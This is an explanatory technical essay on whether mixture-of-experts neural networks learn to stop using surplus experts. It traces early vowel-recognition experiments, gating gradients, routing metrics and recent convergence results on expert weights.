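# Do mixture-of-experts networks learn to ignore experts they do not need?

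## What is a surplus expert, and what would count as pruning it?

A mixture of experts is a neural network that contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a trained gate, or router, that sets how much each expert contributes to the answer for a given input. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed the design as a way to divide a task among networks, so that learning one part would not disturb what the system had learned about another. Many of the largest language models now use it. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes one with 2.8 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), of which 104 billion are active at a time.

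A designer has to choose the number of experts before training, usually without knowing how many the task needs. On the small vowel-recognition task in the 1991 paper, training left two or three experts in use and gave the rest almost no weight. If this always happened, a designer could supply too many experts and let training discard the extras. Whether it does depends on what counts as too many experts and what counts as discarding them.

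### Experts, gate and training

Every expert takes the same input $x$ and produces an output of the same shape, $E_i(x)$. The gate gives each expert a score $s_i(x)$, often just a weighted sum of the input's components plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the mixture's output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs:

$$g_i(x)=\frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}},\qquad y=\sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

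Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights depend only on the gaps between scores. Each extra point of gap multiplies the ratio of two weights by about 2.7, so an expert scoring seven points below another has roughly a thousandth of its weight. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this weighting dense softmax gating in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*. No finite gap brings a weight to exactly zero, so an "ignored" expert in this kind of mixture is one with negligible weight.

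Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. It adjusts the gate and the experts together. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* (Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) describes how, in the mixtures it studies, the gate's weight rises for experts that predict a case better than average, and each expert improves mainly on the cases where its weight is already high. An expert that lags on every case therefore loses both weight and training signal.

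### From running every expert to running a few

The early mixtures ran every expert on every input, even an expert with a weight of one in a million, so lowering an expert's weight saved no computation. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) solved this with top-k routing. Their gate keeps the $k$ highest scores and replaces the others with minus infinity before the softmax, so the other experts get weights of exactly zero and the computer can skip them. They also made the mixture one layer inside a larger language model, where the gate chooses experts separately at each position in the text. Their model with 4,096 experts, four of them active per input, had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) 24 percent lower than that of models with about the same amount of computation.

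Current language models repeat such layers many times and route each token, a word or part of one, separately. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a standard model for comparison. It has 127 routed experts per layer plus one shared expert that always runs, with eight active for each token. Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token.

Under top-k routing, an expert outside the top $k$ for an input contributes nothing to the layer's output and learns nothing from that input. But $k$ experts must run even when one might be enough, and the gate can give some of them almost no weight. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that, under its own routing method, some selected experts contributed almost nothing to the layer's output. So selection is weak evidence that the network uses an expert. An even spread of inputs across experts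 is also weak evidence, because designers of large models usually add load balancing, which pushes training toward equal use of all experts.

### Surplus by need

An expert is surplus if a model trained well without it would reach the same loss as a model trained with it. This doesn't depend on how many tokens the router sends to the expert, so even a heavily used expert can be surplus. If an expert receives few tokens, it may be because the model was trained poorly, and a better-trained model would have used it.

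The direct test for surplus experts is to train with fewer. *Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tried three, six and eight experts per layer on a set of robot manipulation tasks. The average scores were 0.957, 0.958 and 0.950, differences of about the size of the reported error margins. By that test, at least half of the experts in the six-expert layers were surplus, whatever inputs they were handling. In the experiment of Shazeer and colleagues, by contrast, models without most of the thousands of experts predicted text clearly worse, so those experts can hardly have been surplus as a group.

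The words "trained well" matter because a mixture can have enough experts to represent the data and still fail to learn it. In *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026) fitted mixtures of various sizes to artificial data generated from a known number $m$ of simple linear experts. Mixtures with exactly $m$ experts could represent the data perfectly, but training from random gates seldom found that solution when $m$ was large. Training commonly succeeded only with around $m \log m$ experts, enough for at least one gate to start near each cluster in the data. The finished model did not need the extra experts, but they had helped training find it. They count as surplus here, although a designer who left them out at the start might well have ended up with a worse model.

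Surplus is also more a property of a group of experts than of any single expert. If two experts do the same job, the task requires only one of them, and either will do. We can therefore count the surplus experts in a group even when there is no answer to whether a particular expert is surplus.

### Where a surplus expert can end up

Training can leave a surplus expert silent, meaning its gate weight or output is close to zero on every input. Engineers often call such an expert dead. Jacobs and colleagues describe one in a mixture of four, whose weight was "effectively 0 for all cases", so deleting it would not change the mixture's output.

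A surplus expert can also become a duplicate, which computes nearly the same function as another expert and shares that expert's inputs. Routing alone does not reveal duplicates, because the gate still sends them inputs. Detecting them requires swapping experts and measuring the change in loss, as *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (2026) did in one layer of an image generator. In versions with more than 64 experts, trained without an additional alignment objective, about half the experts could be replaced by another with a 0.1 percent rise in loss. With 512 experts, 44 percent could not be replaced this way. This is a good working test, but it can overcount duplicates, since an expert whose output hardly matters will pass even if it does not resemble its replacement.

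Or the expert can stay untrained, near its random starting values, but still contribute to the output. In a dense mixture this happens if the gate never lowers the expert's weight, and the other experts then have to adjust to its output.

For the 1991 claim, self-pruning means that ordinary training makes surplus experts stop contributing to the output, without a separate removal step. A network full of duplicate experts has not pruned itself, even if an engineer could later merge them without hurting performance. An untrained expert is even further from being pruned, because the rest of the network has come to depend on it.

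### Three measures of irrelevance

Researchers judge how much an expert matters in three main ways. The one that takes the least compute is routing share, the fraction of inputs or of gate weight that the expert receives over a dataset. *MoRE* (2026), for instance, counts the fraction of a layer's routed tokens that go to each expert. Shazeer and colleagues point out that counting inputs and adding up weights can give different answers, because one expert may receive a few inputs with large weights and another many inputs with small ones. The second measure is the size of the expert's parameters or output. The third is ablation, which means switching the expert off and measuring how much the loss rises.

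A small invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose a layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, and its gate picks one expert per input. The task is to return $2x$ for an input $x$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and the loss is the average squared error. Any single expert could do this task. After training, A and B both compute $2x$. The gate sends $+1$ to A and $-1$ to B, with each as its second choice for the other's input. C and D never receive any inputs.

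| Expert | Computes | Routing share | Size of its parameter | Loss rise if its output is set to zero | Loss rise if its inputs go to the gate's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2x$ | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | $2x$ | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | $5x$ | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| D | $0.1x$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four experts are surplus. Ranking the experts by size puts C first, although C does nothing. Routing share makes A and B look indispensable, although either one can be removed. Ablation gives two answers for A, depending on whether the gate can reassign A's inputs to other experts, so a reported ablation result means little without that information. Even with reassignment, testing one expert at a time misses the fact that A and B can't both be removed. All four experts score zero individually, but removing A and B together sends the inputs to C or D, with a loss of 9 or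 3.6.

Ablation can also make the opposite error and count a surplus expert as useful. Suppose the gate is dense and gives C, which is stuck at a random starting value of $5x$, a weight of 0.05 on every input, with the remaining 0.95 going to A or B. To keep the total at $2x$, A and B must compute about $1.84x$. Removing C and scaling the other weights back up to one raises the loss from zero to about 0.025. This makes C look useful, but it is surplus, since a model trained without it would have zero loss. Ablation measures how much the finished model depends on an expert, which can differ from what the task needs.

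The disagreement also appears beyond toy cases. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing statistics predict ablation results in three open language models. At each of 200 token positions per layer, they ranked the active experts by a statistic, such as usage rate or typical output size, then zeroed the top-ranked and bottom-ranked experts in turn and compared the damage. Across 60 combinations of statistic and layer, none reliably identified the expert that mattered more. One reason is that removing a single expert makes little difference in much of the network. In OLMoE, one of the three models, removing seven of a token's eight active experts in a layer raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss) in the early and middle layers tested, compared with 0.431 in the last layer. These results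 cast doubt on using usage rates to judge an expert's importance, but they have no bearing on silent experts, because the test compared only experts active on a given token.

### Counting experts in use

A common summary of routing shares is the effective number of experts, one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

For four experts with shares of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the squares add up to 0.5 and the effective number is 2. If each expert has a share of 0.25, the squares add up to 0.25 and the effective number is 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an effective number of about 1.9, although all four experts have nonzero shares.

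The effective number describes how experts are used, and it can be higher or lower than the number needed. In the invented layer it is 2, although one expert would be enough. It can also fall below the number needed, because experts for rare inputs add little to it. When Candocia and colleagues drew their data from true experts with unequal frequencies, the true mixture had an effective number of only 3.79, which is necessarily smaller than its count of experts.

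Authors also differ in what they average. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (2026) separates local usage, the spread of weight on a typical input, from global usage, the spread after averaging the weights over the whole dataset. A gate that sends each input to a single expert but divides the inputs evenly among four has an effective number of 1 locally and 4 globally. Only the global figure is relevant to silent experts. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a local count based on entropy, another measure of spread. In its seven-expert emotion-recognition model, a change to the gate raised that count from 1.88 to 3.25 with no significant change in accuracy.

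### The question in two halves

Nowlan and Hinton found that many experts ended with negligible weight, and credited their mixtures' good performance on new speakers partly to "pruning of excess parameters as the system is trained". *Robust Experts* (2025), a study of image classifiers, treats unused experts as a fault, which it calls "routing collapse" or "dying experts". In its explanation, experts that receive more inputs early on improve sooner, and the gate then picks them more often. That process would leave other experts unused whether or not the task needed them.

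The claim that these networks learn to ignore experts they do not need combines two independent claims. The first is that training silences surplus experts. Testing it requires knowing how many experts the task needs, either by using artificial data or by training smaller models, and then checking whether the excess experts fall silent or remain as duplicates and untrained experts. The second is that the experts silenced during training are in fact surplus. Ablation cannot test this, because switching off a silent expert has no effect by definition. The test is whether a model that uses more of its experts reaches a lower loss.

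## What did the first mixture-of-experts experiments find?

The 1991 paper by Jacobs and colleagues is about dividing a task among experts, and it mentions unused experts only in its results.

### Four vowels, up to eight experts

The data came from 75 men, women and children saying words that begin with "h" and end with "d". The task was to tell four vowels apart using two numbers per example, the speaker's first and second formants. Formants are resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, and each vowel occupies its own region on a chart of the first two, as Hinton explains in the lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*. The four vowels form two overlapping pairs on this chart, and one pair is the vowels of "heed" and "hid".

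Each expert could draw only one straight boundary on this chart. A single expert's boundary for all four vowels was therefore a compromise between the two pairs, while two experts could handle one pair each.

Jacobs and colleagues trained mixtures of four and eight experts on 50 of the speakers and tested them on the other 25. For comparison they trained ordinary networks with one hidden layer of 6 or 12 units, which had roughly as many parameters as the mixtures. All the systems used plain gradient descent with a fixed step size and one update per epoch (a full pass through the training set). Each run stopped when the average squared error on the training set reached 0.08. The figures are averages over 25 runs per system.

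| System | Experts in use at the end | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Epochs needed | Standard deviation of epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, 4 experts | 2 or 3 | 88% | 90% | 1,124 | 23 |
| Mixture, 8 experts | 2 or 3 | 88% | 90% | 1,083 | 12 |
| Ordinary network, 6 hidden units | – | 88% | 90% | 2,209 | 83 |
| Ordinary network, 12 hidden units | – | 88% | 90% | 2,435 | 124 |

In every mixture run, all but two or three experts ended with a gate weight of effectively zero on every example. One or two experts went unused in the four-expert mixtures, and five or six in the eight-expert mixtures. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that a mixture "tends to use as few experts as it can".

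In one eight-expert run, the gate began by giving all experts equal weight, so each expert received errors from all four vowels and all moved toward the same compromise boundary. Then some experts began to receive more of their error from one pair of vowels than from the other, and their boundaries drifted apart. One expert came to handle the vowels in "heed" and "hid". Two others both approached the best straight boundary for the second pair and then separated, each covering part of a boundary that is slightly curved. The other five stopped contributing to the output.

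Some runs reached the 0.08 target with only two experts in use, so a third was not necessary to meet it. A third expert might have allowed a lower error, since two straight lines follow a curve better than one, but training stopped at the target, before any such difference could appear. Test accuracy was not much help either, because the scores were identical. Jacobs and colleagues attributed this to the data, in which small shifts of the boundaries did not change which examples the systems got wrong. The experiment therefore showed that experts become inactive, but it gave little evidence about whether more active experts would have helped.

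Extra experts did not reduce accuracy, and the mixture with eight experts needed about 4 percent fewer epochs than the one with four, a small but statistically significant gain. Doubling the hidden layer of the ordinary network increased the number of epochs. The larger mixture did not save computation, however, because every expert ran on every example, so each epoch took roughly twice as much computation with eight experts as with four. Jacobs and colleagues do not explain why it needed fewer epochs. Perhaps, with more random starting points, some expert is more likely to begin close to a useful boundary. Extra experts similarly helped training succeed in the artificial-data study by Candocia and colleagues.

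### Three error functions

The vowel result also depended on how the researchers scored the mixture during training. Let $d$ be the correct output for an example, with $g_i$ and $E_i$ again standing for the gate weights and the experts' outputs. Jacobs and colleagues compare three error functions:

$$L_{\text{blend}}=\Big\|d-\sum_i g_iE_i\Big\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{choice}}=\sum_i g_i\,\|d-E_i\|^2$$

$$L_{\text{likelihood}}=-\log\sum_i g_i\,e^{-\frac12\|d-E_i\|^2}$$

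The first error measure compares the correct output with the blend of all the experts' outputs. Jacobs had used it in 1990 with an earlier set of co-authors. The second is what the average squared error would be if the gate picked a single expert at random, with the gate weights as probabilities. The third treats each expert's output as the centre of a bell curve of possible answers. It adds the curves together, weighted by the gate, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability this gives to the correct answer (leaving out a constant).

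In an invented case, the correct output is 3, expert A produces 2, expert B produces 6, and the gate gives each expert a weight of 0.5. The table shows how strongly gradient descent pushes each output and which gate weights would minimise the error if the experts did not change.

| Error function | Push on A (now at 2) | Push on B (now at 6) | Best gate weights for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | down, 1 | down, 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
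| Choice | up, 1 | down, 3 | 1 and 0 |
| Likelihood | up, 0.98 | down, 0.05 | 1 and 0 |

With the blended error, A moves away from the correct answer, because the blend of 4 is too high and lowering A brings it down. Each expert learns to correct the error left by the others. Hinton uses this situation to explain why averaging experts during training makes them cooperate instead of specialise. The blended error also favours a gate that keeps both experts, since a mix of three parts A to one part B is exactly right and neither expert is right alone. Jacobs and colleagues report that this error function tends to produce solutions that use many experts for each example. In the 1990 work, Jacobs and co-authors had added penalties to push the system toward one active expert.

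With either of the other two functions, every expert has to produce the whole answer by itself. Changes elsewhere in the mixture can strengthen or weaken the push on A, but they can't reverse it. The experts compete in the sense that the gate does best by giving all its weight to whichever expert is closest.

Jacobs and colleagues found that the second function worked but the third worked better, and they used the third for the vowel runs. The difference matters most early in training, when the gate still weights the experts equally. In the example, the second function corrects B, the worse expert, three times as strongly as A. The third corrects A about 18 times as strongly as B, so the expert that already does better on an example improves fastest on it.

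Competition for each example still doesn't guarantee that any expert goes unused. In *Why it helps to combine models*, a later set of lecture slides, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues sum up the effect of the second error function as "Most experts end up ignoring most targets". But an expert that ignores nine examples in ten could still be indispensable for the tenth. And if two experts compute exactly the same thing, none of the three errors changes when the gate shifts weight between them, so the error functions don't favour dropping one. The reason the vowel mixtures dropped their extra experts has to do with the path training took, particularly how the gate's weights and the experts' outputs change together.

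The choice of error function also limits how far the result applies to language models. A mixture-of-experts layer inside a larger network passes the combined output of its active experts to the next layer, and there is no correct output to compare each expert with separately. Training such a layer is closer to using the first error function, which Jacobs and colleagues rejected because it made experts cooperate.

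### Ten vowels, up to twenty experts

Nowlan and Hinton moved to a harder version of the task, with ten vowels and 1,494 examples from 75 speakers. Their mixtures had 10 or 20 experts, each with a hidden layer, so the experts were no longer limited to straight boundaries. They used the likelihood error with narrower bell curves, with a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of the 1 in the formula above. Narrower curves give the closer expert a much larger share of the credit. If two experts with equal gate weights miss the correct output by 0.2 and 0.6, the closer one gets 54 percent of the credit with a standard deviation of 1 and 93 percent with 0.25.

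The mixtures beat single networks with every kind of input the researchers tried. Given only the two formants, the mixtures misclassified 15.1 percent of vowels from new speakers, compared with 23.3 percent for single networks. Nowlan and Hinton report that so many experts were inactive that the final mixture very often effectively used less than half of its original parameters.

Their suggestion that this pruning helped with new speakers rests on indirect evidence. One mixture started with almost 3,600 parameters, while the single network it was compared with had slightly more than 1,200. The mixture was still the larger model at the end unless about two-thirds of its parameters were no longer in use. Nowlan and Hinton also rule out overfitting (learning quirks of the training data) as the cause of the single networks' poor results, because those networks did worse on their own training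 data than the mixtures did on new speakers. So pruning may explain why so many spare parameters did the mixtures little harm, but it can't account for much of the mixtures' lead over the single networks. The study does not include a comparison with mixtures that had fewer experts from the start, which would have been more informative.

In one variant, the experts received the formants and the gate received only the speaker's identity, so the gate could weight the experts independently for each of the 75 speakers. Nowlan and Hinton list the most heavily weighted expert for each speaker in a typical mixture of ten. Six experts ranked first for 32, 21, 13, 6, 2 and 1 speakers, and the other four ranked first for no one. The largest group contained 27 of the 32 men, and the next largest contained 13 of the 15 children and eight women. Counting only each speaker's top expert, the effective number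 of experts is about 3.4.

This is partial pruning at best. Four experts ended up unused or nearly unused, but one was still used for a single child. It may have captured something unusual about that child's speech, or training may have stopped before merging it with another expert. We can't tell which from the counts alone.

Mixtures that were given the speaker's identity still misclassified 4.6 percent of the training examples on average, while the best methods tuned to individual speakers had reached about 2.5 percent. Nowlan and Hinton blame the heavy overlap between vowels, which makes good solutions very hard to find with gradient descent. Experts were therefore going unused in models that had not found the best available solution, and some of them might have been useful in a better one.

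### Three experts for two vision tasks

Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, tested whether training would match experts to tasks that suited them. The input was one of nine objects at one of nine places on a simulated retina. A separate signal indicated whether to identify the object (the "what" task) or give its location (the "where" task). The gate received only this signal. One expert had 36 hidden units, one had 18 and one had none.

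The "where" task was simple enough for the expert without hidden units to learn. In every run, that expert learned it and one of the two larger experts learned the "what" task, which presumably left the third expert without a task. But Jacobs and Jordan report no gate weights, so their study is weaker evidence than the vowel experiments that networks learn to ignore experts they do not need.

The experiment also counts against the idea that such systems use as few experts as they can, because the competition between experts favoured a good division of labour rather than the smallest number of experts. Jacobs and Jordan point out that one of the larger experts could have learned both tasks, but they call this solution unsatisfactory because it would not divide the work. If that expert could have matched the accuracy of the pair, two of the three experts were unnecessary, and the system learned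 to ignore at most one of them.

A second experiment used a mixture of six experts to control a simulated robot arm that carried payloads of different masses. The mixture learned faster than a single network and assigned different experts to different ranges of mass, such as light, medium and heavy. The paper does not report how many of the six experts the mixture ended up using.

### The missing comparison

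A modern hobby project, cybertronai's *Vowel discrimination via adaptive mixtures of local experts*, repeated the four-vowel experiment with 76 speakers and four linear experts. The gate consistently silenced two of the four experts, but which two depended on the random start. The project trained the network on small batches of examples, so the effect does not seem to require the full-batch training used in 1991.

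The speed advantage did not reappear. Over five runs, the mixture took about 22 epochs to reach 90 percent test accuracy, while an ordinary network of equal size took about 12. The original also used just two formants, so cybertronai is wrong to attribute the difference to richer input in the original. The different training method and stopping criterion are more likely causes. Of the 1991 findings, faster learning therefore looks more fragile than silent experts.

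All of these mixtures were tiny by current standards, and none had load balancing to push inputs back toward neglected experts. More importantly for the question of need, nobody brought the silent experts back into use to see whether the error would fall. The cybertronai project suggests moving them to regions where the mixture makes many mistakes, but only as a future experiment.

Researchers nevertheless soon treated spare experts as harmless. In *Mixtures of Controllers for Jump Linear and Non-linear Plants*, Cacciatore and Nowlan adapted the design to control machines that switch between several modes of behaviour, with one expert per mode. If the number of modes is unknown, they advise in a footnote, "it is safest to overestimate it". Their experiments did not test this advice, as each used two experts for a system with two modes.

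## How does gradient descent turn an expert down?

The way a single training step changes the gate's scores helps explain why the vowel mixtures stopped using their spare experts.

### The push on a gate score

For one training example, let $e_i=\|d-E_i\|^2$ be expert $i$'s squared error and $\bar e=\sum_j g_je_j$ the average error, weighted by the gate. Raising the score $s_i$ raises the expert's own weight at the rate $g_i(1-g_i)$. It also lowers every other weight $g_j$ at the rate $g_ig_j$, because the weights have to add up to one. With the error function that scores each expert separately, the score therefore affects the loss as follows:

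$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{choice}}}{\partial s_i}=g_ie_i-g_i\sum_j g_je_j=g_i\,(e_i-\bar e).$$

Gradient descent raises the score of an expert whose error is smaller than the weighted average and lowers the score of one whose error is larger. The size of the change depends on how far the expert's error is from the average and on how much weight the expert already has.

The likelihood error leads to a similar rule. Write $\ell_i=e^{-e_i/2}$ for how well expert $i$'s bell curve fits the correct answer, and

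$$h_i=\frac{g_i\ell_i}{\sum_j g_j\ell_j},\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{likelihood}}}{\partial s_i}=g_i-h_i.$$

The gate weight $g_i$ is an estimate of the probability that expert $i$ is right, made before the target output is known. The expert's posterior responsibility, $h_i$, is the same estimate updated using the target. Each gradient descent step moves $g_i$ toward $h_i$.

For the blended error, which is the closest of the three to what happens inside a language model, the gradient on an expert's score is $2g_i\,(y-d)\cdot(E_i-y)$, where $y$ is the blend. The score therefore rises when giving the expert more weight would bring the blend closer to the correct answer. This can favour a bad expert. In the earlier case, the correct output is 3 and experts A and B produce 2 and 6. If their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the blend is 2.8, which is too low, so gradient descent raises B's score even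 though B's squared error is nine times A's.

### Worse experts and redundant experts

Suppose three experts start with equal weights and have errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. The weighted average is about 0.233. One step of size 1 on the first error function gives:

| Expert | Error | Gradient on its score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.044 | 0.333 | 0.348 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.044 | 0.333 | 0.348 |
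| C | 0.5 | +0.089 | 0.333 | 0.304 |

The likelihood error gives gradients with the same signs but about half the size. With the narrower bell curves that Nowlan and Hinton used, the gradient on C's score would be 0.31, which may partly explain why so many of their experts stopped contributing.

C keeps losing weight as long as its error is higher than that of A and B. A and B receive identical updates, so their weights stay equal. Once C's weight is negligible, the average error is 0.1, which is also the error of A and of B, so the gate stops changing. In this example, gradient descent has removed the inferior expert but kept both A and B, although one of them would be enough.

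But A and B stay tied only if they start equal. If the weights begin at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, both A and B gain from C's decline, but A gains more because its larger weight multiplies its push. By the time C is down to 0.01, A has 0.71 and B has 0.28, although their errors have been the same throughout. The gap keeps widening as long as C has any weight left, but very slowly. After more than ten thousand steps, with C at 0.0001, B still has about 0.06. So a redundant expert can lose weight just because it started with less, as a side effect of the worse expert's decline. If A and B were the only two experts, the gate would not change the split between them.

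### Why the weight fades without reaching zero

A worse expert's decline slows down as it proceeds. Its weight multiplies the push on its score, and a given change in the score then changes the weight only in proportion to the weight itself. The weight therefore enters twice. In the example with equal starting weights, C's weight $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-0.6\,x^2(1-x)^2,$$

where one unit of $t$ is a step of size 1 and 0.6 is one and a half times the error gap of 0.4.

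| C's weight | Steps needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 175 |
| 0.001 | 1,680 |
| 0.0001 | 16,700 |

Each further tenfold drop in the weight takes about ten times as long as the one before, so the weight shrinks roughly as $1/t$ and never becomes zero. This calculation assumes plain gradient descent, fixed errors and a score that training can adjust freely. A real gate computes its scores from the input with shared parameters, and a different optimiser can considerably change how fast the weight shrinks.

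The same equations appear in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which of several actions to take and the reward acts as a negative error. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved that the expected shortfall from the best action shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, and that plain gradient descent on softmax scores cannot shrink it faster, apart from constant factors. The shortfall is the sum of each worse action's probability times the reward lost by choosing it, so worse actions can't lose their probability much faster either. Adding a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out makes convergence exponentially fast, but to a compromise in which every action keeps some probability.

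Their analysis also shows that an expert can lose weight even when it does better than the weighted average. Jacobs and colleagues write that such an expert's responsibility for the case increases. Its score always does, but its weight can still fall if another expert's score rises faster. Take errors of 0, 0.1 and 0.9 with weights of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. The first expert is perfect, yet its score rises by only 0.003 in a step of size 1, while the second expert's rises by 0.056. The perfect expert's weight drops from 0.020 to 0.019. Mei and colleagues prove that, with fixed rewards and exact gradients, training eventually settles on the best option. But their bound on the time this takes grows with the inverse square of the lowest probability the best option has along the way, so training that stops early may leave the best expert with almost no weight.

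### The feedback loop

So far the experts' errors have stayed fixed, but in practice the experts learn too, at speeds that depend on the gate. With the error function from the three-expert example, the pull on expert $i$'s output toward the correct answer is $2g_i(d-E_i)$, so an expert with twice the weight learns twice as fast from the same mistake. The faster learner then gains more weight, and the loop repeats.

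Whether the loop ends with one expert's weight near zero depends on how fast the experts learn relative to the gate. Suppose two experts should both output 0, so either one alone could do the task, and they start at 1.0 and 1.2 with equal gate weights. If the experts' outputs and the gate's scores learn at the same speed, both experts reach the right answer before the gate weights change much, and the weights settle at about 0.53 and 0.47. If the experts learn at a tenth of the gate's speed, their early difference lasts long enough to shift the weights to about 0.965 and 0.035. If the experts do not learn at all, the second one's weight declines toward zero.

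*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (Kiselev, 2026) uses a simpler model to show how abruptly such a loop can start. Each of two experts has a score that rises by $a$ when the gate picks that expert and decays at a rate $\gamma$. A temperature $T$ controls how strongly the gate responds to score differences. An even split is stable as long as $a\le 2\gamma T$. Above that threshold, any imbalance grows until one expert dominates. With $\gamma=T=1$ and $a=3$, for example, the dominant expert ends up with about 93 percent of the inputs. Removing the cause of the imbalance is not enough to reverse it. In this example, an external bias toward the neglected expert has no lasting effect unless it exceeds about 0.42, measured in the same units as $a$, at which point the experts abruptly switch roles. With $N$ experts, the even split becomes unstable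 at $a=N\gamma T$.

This model assumes that picking an expert raises its score whether or not the expert did well, so the quality of the experts doesn't affect which one wins. Kiselev also trained a small network with two linear experts on a task that needed both. When the gate had a strong enough built-in bias toward one expert, it sent every input to that expert and the error went up. The loop can therefore make the gate stop using an expert that the task needs as easily as one it doesn't.

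Under top-k routing, the loop is more abrupt. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, work out how training on one token changes the gate and the experts it selects. For each selected expert, training shifts both the gate's weights for that expert and the expert's own input weights along the direction of the token's representation. Both sets of weights therefore build up a record of the same tokens. In three open language models, tokens with higher gate scores also produced stronger responses inside the selected expert.

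The prediction loss sends no gradient to the score of an expert outside the top $k$, while the selected experts keep changing. This holds for gates that apply the softmax after the selection, as in the design by Shazeer and colleagues. If the softmax comes first and covers all experts, an unselected score still affects the selected weights slightly and so receives a small gradient. Ahrac and colleagues point out that a load-balancing penalty also reaches every expert's score on every token, so it can act on an expert that the prediction loss no longer affects.

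### Which experts keep their weight if the experts are fixed

The most detailed mathematical account of these effects is by Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They use the blended squared error and treat training as a continuous flow. Let $c_i$ be the rate at which the loss changes with the weight $g_i$, and let $J$ be the table of rates at which each weight responds to each score. Then

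$$J=\operatorname{diag}(g)-gg^{\top},\qquad \frac{dg}{dt}=-J^2c.$$

The table $J$ appears twice for the same reason C's weight did above. It first converts the loss gradient into a change in the scores, then converts that change into a change in the weights.

When the experts are fixed, geometry largely determines which of them keep their weight. If each expert's output is a point, the blends that the gate can produce fill the shape spanned by these points, such as a triangle for three experts in a plane. The best blend is the point in the shape nearest to the target. If that point lies on an edge, only the experts on that edge can contribute to it, and by the theorem, the total weight of all the others goes to zero.

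In one of their examples, the experts sit at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target at (0.35, −0.2) lies just below the edge between the first two. The best blend is (0.35, 0), with 65 percent from the first expert and 35 percent from the second. Adding the third expert would not improve the blend, so its weight falls toward zero, though it is still about 0.0016 at time 2,000. If the target moves inside the triangle, to (0.30, 0.25), the best weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, so all three experts remain in use.

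The theorem applies once the loss has dropped below that of every false stopping point, where the flow moves no score although a better blend exists. One such point puts all the weight on a single corner. Xu and colleagues tried 600 random starts in the triangle. In 130 the loss began below the required level, and in 448 it got there later and the predicted edge won. In the other 22 the edge had not yet won by time 2,000, and 15 of these were still above the required level. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so training does not start on a false stopping point, but it can spend a long time near one.

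The theorem covers experts that would make the blend worse, but it leaves the outcome open for experts that are merely redundant. In another example, three experts lie in a row along the winning edge, and a mix of the outer two can do what the middle one does, so many sets of weights give the same best blend. The theorem guarantees that the experts off the edge fade, but it doesn't determine whether the middle expert keeps its weight.

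### What changes when the experts can learn

Their second main result seems to contradict the first. It applies when all experts share a single target and training can move their outputs freely. If the experts learn at any speed above zero, every weight settles at a value above zero, whatever the starting point, so no expert is turned off completely.

The proof relies on how fast the error shrinks. Gradient descent can always adjust the experts to reduce the gap between the network's output and the target, so the gap shrinks exponentially. The updates to the gate's scores are proportional to the gap, so their total over all time is finite. Each score therefore moves by a finite amount, which leaves its expert with a positive weight. The two-expert example above behaved this way, although it used a different error function.

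However, the guaranteed minimum can be too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment. The proof's formula gives a minimum below $10^{-63}$ for eight experts with equal starting weights, a starting gap of 1, an initial output matrix of size 1 and equal learning speeds. Xu and colleagues also show that if the experts learn slowly enough, the weights stay arbitrarily close to the fixed-expert path over any given stretch of training. An expert can then look discarded when training stops, even though its weight would eventually settle at a positive value if training continued.

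The squared error also matters. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied the same equations as a model of attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in a text. Their model multiplies a trainable matrix by softmax weights with trainable scores, which amounts to a dense mixture whose experts each have one adjustable output vector. They proved that with the logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no classification, all the weight goes to the single expert whose starting output pointed furthest in the right direction. Any one expert could do the job, so the others are surplus, and here ordinary training does turn them off.

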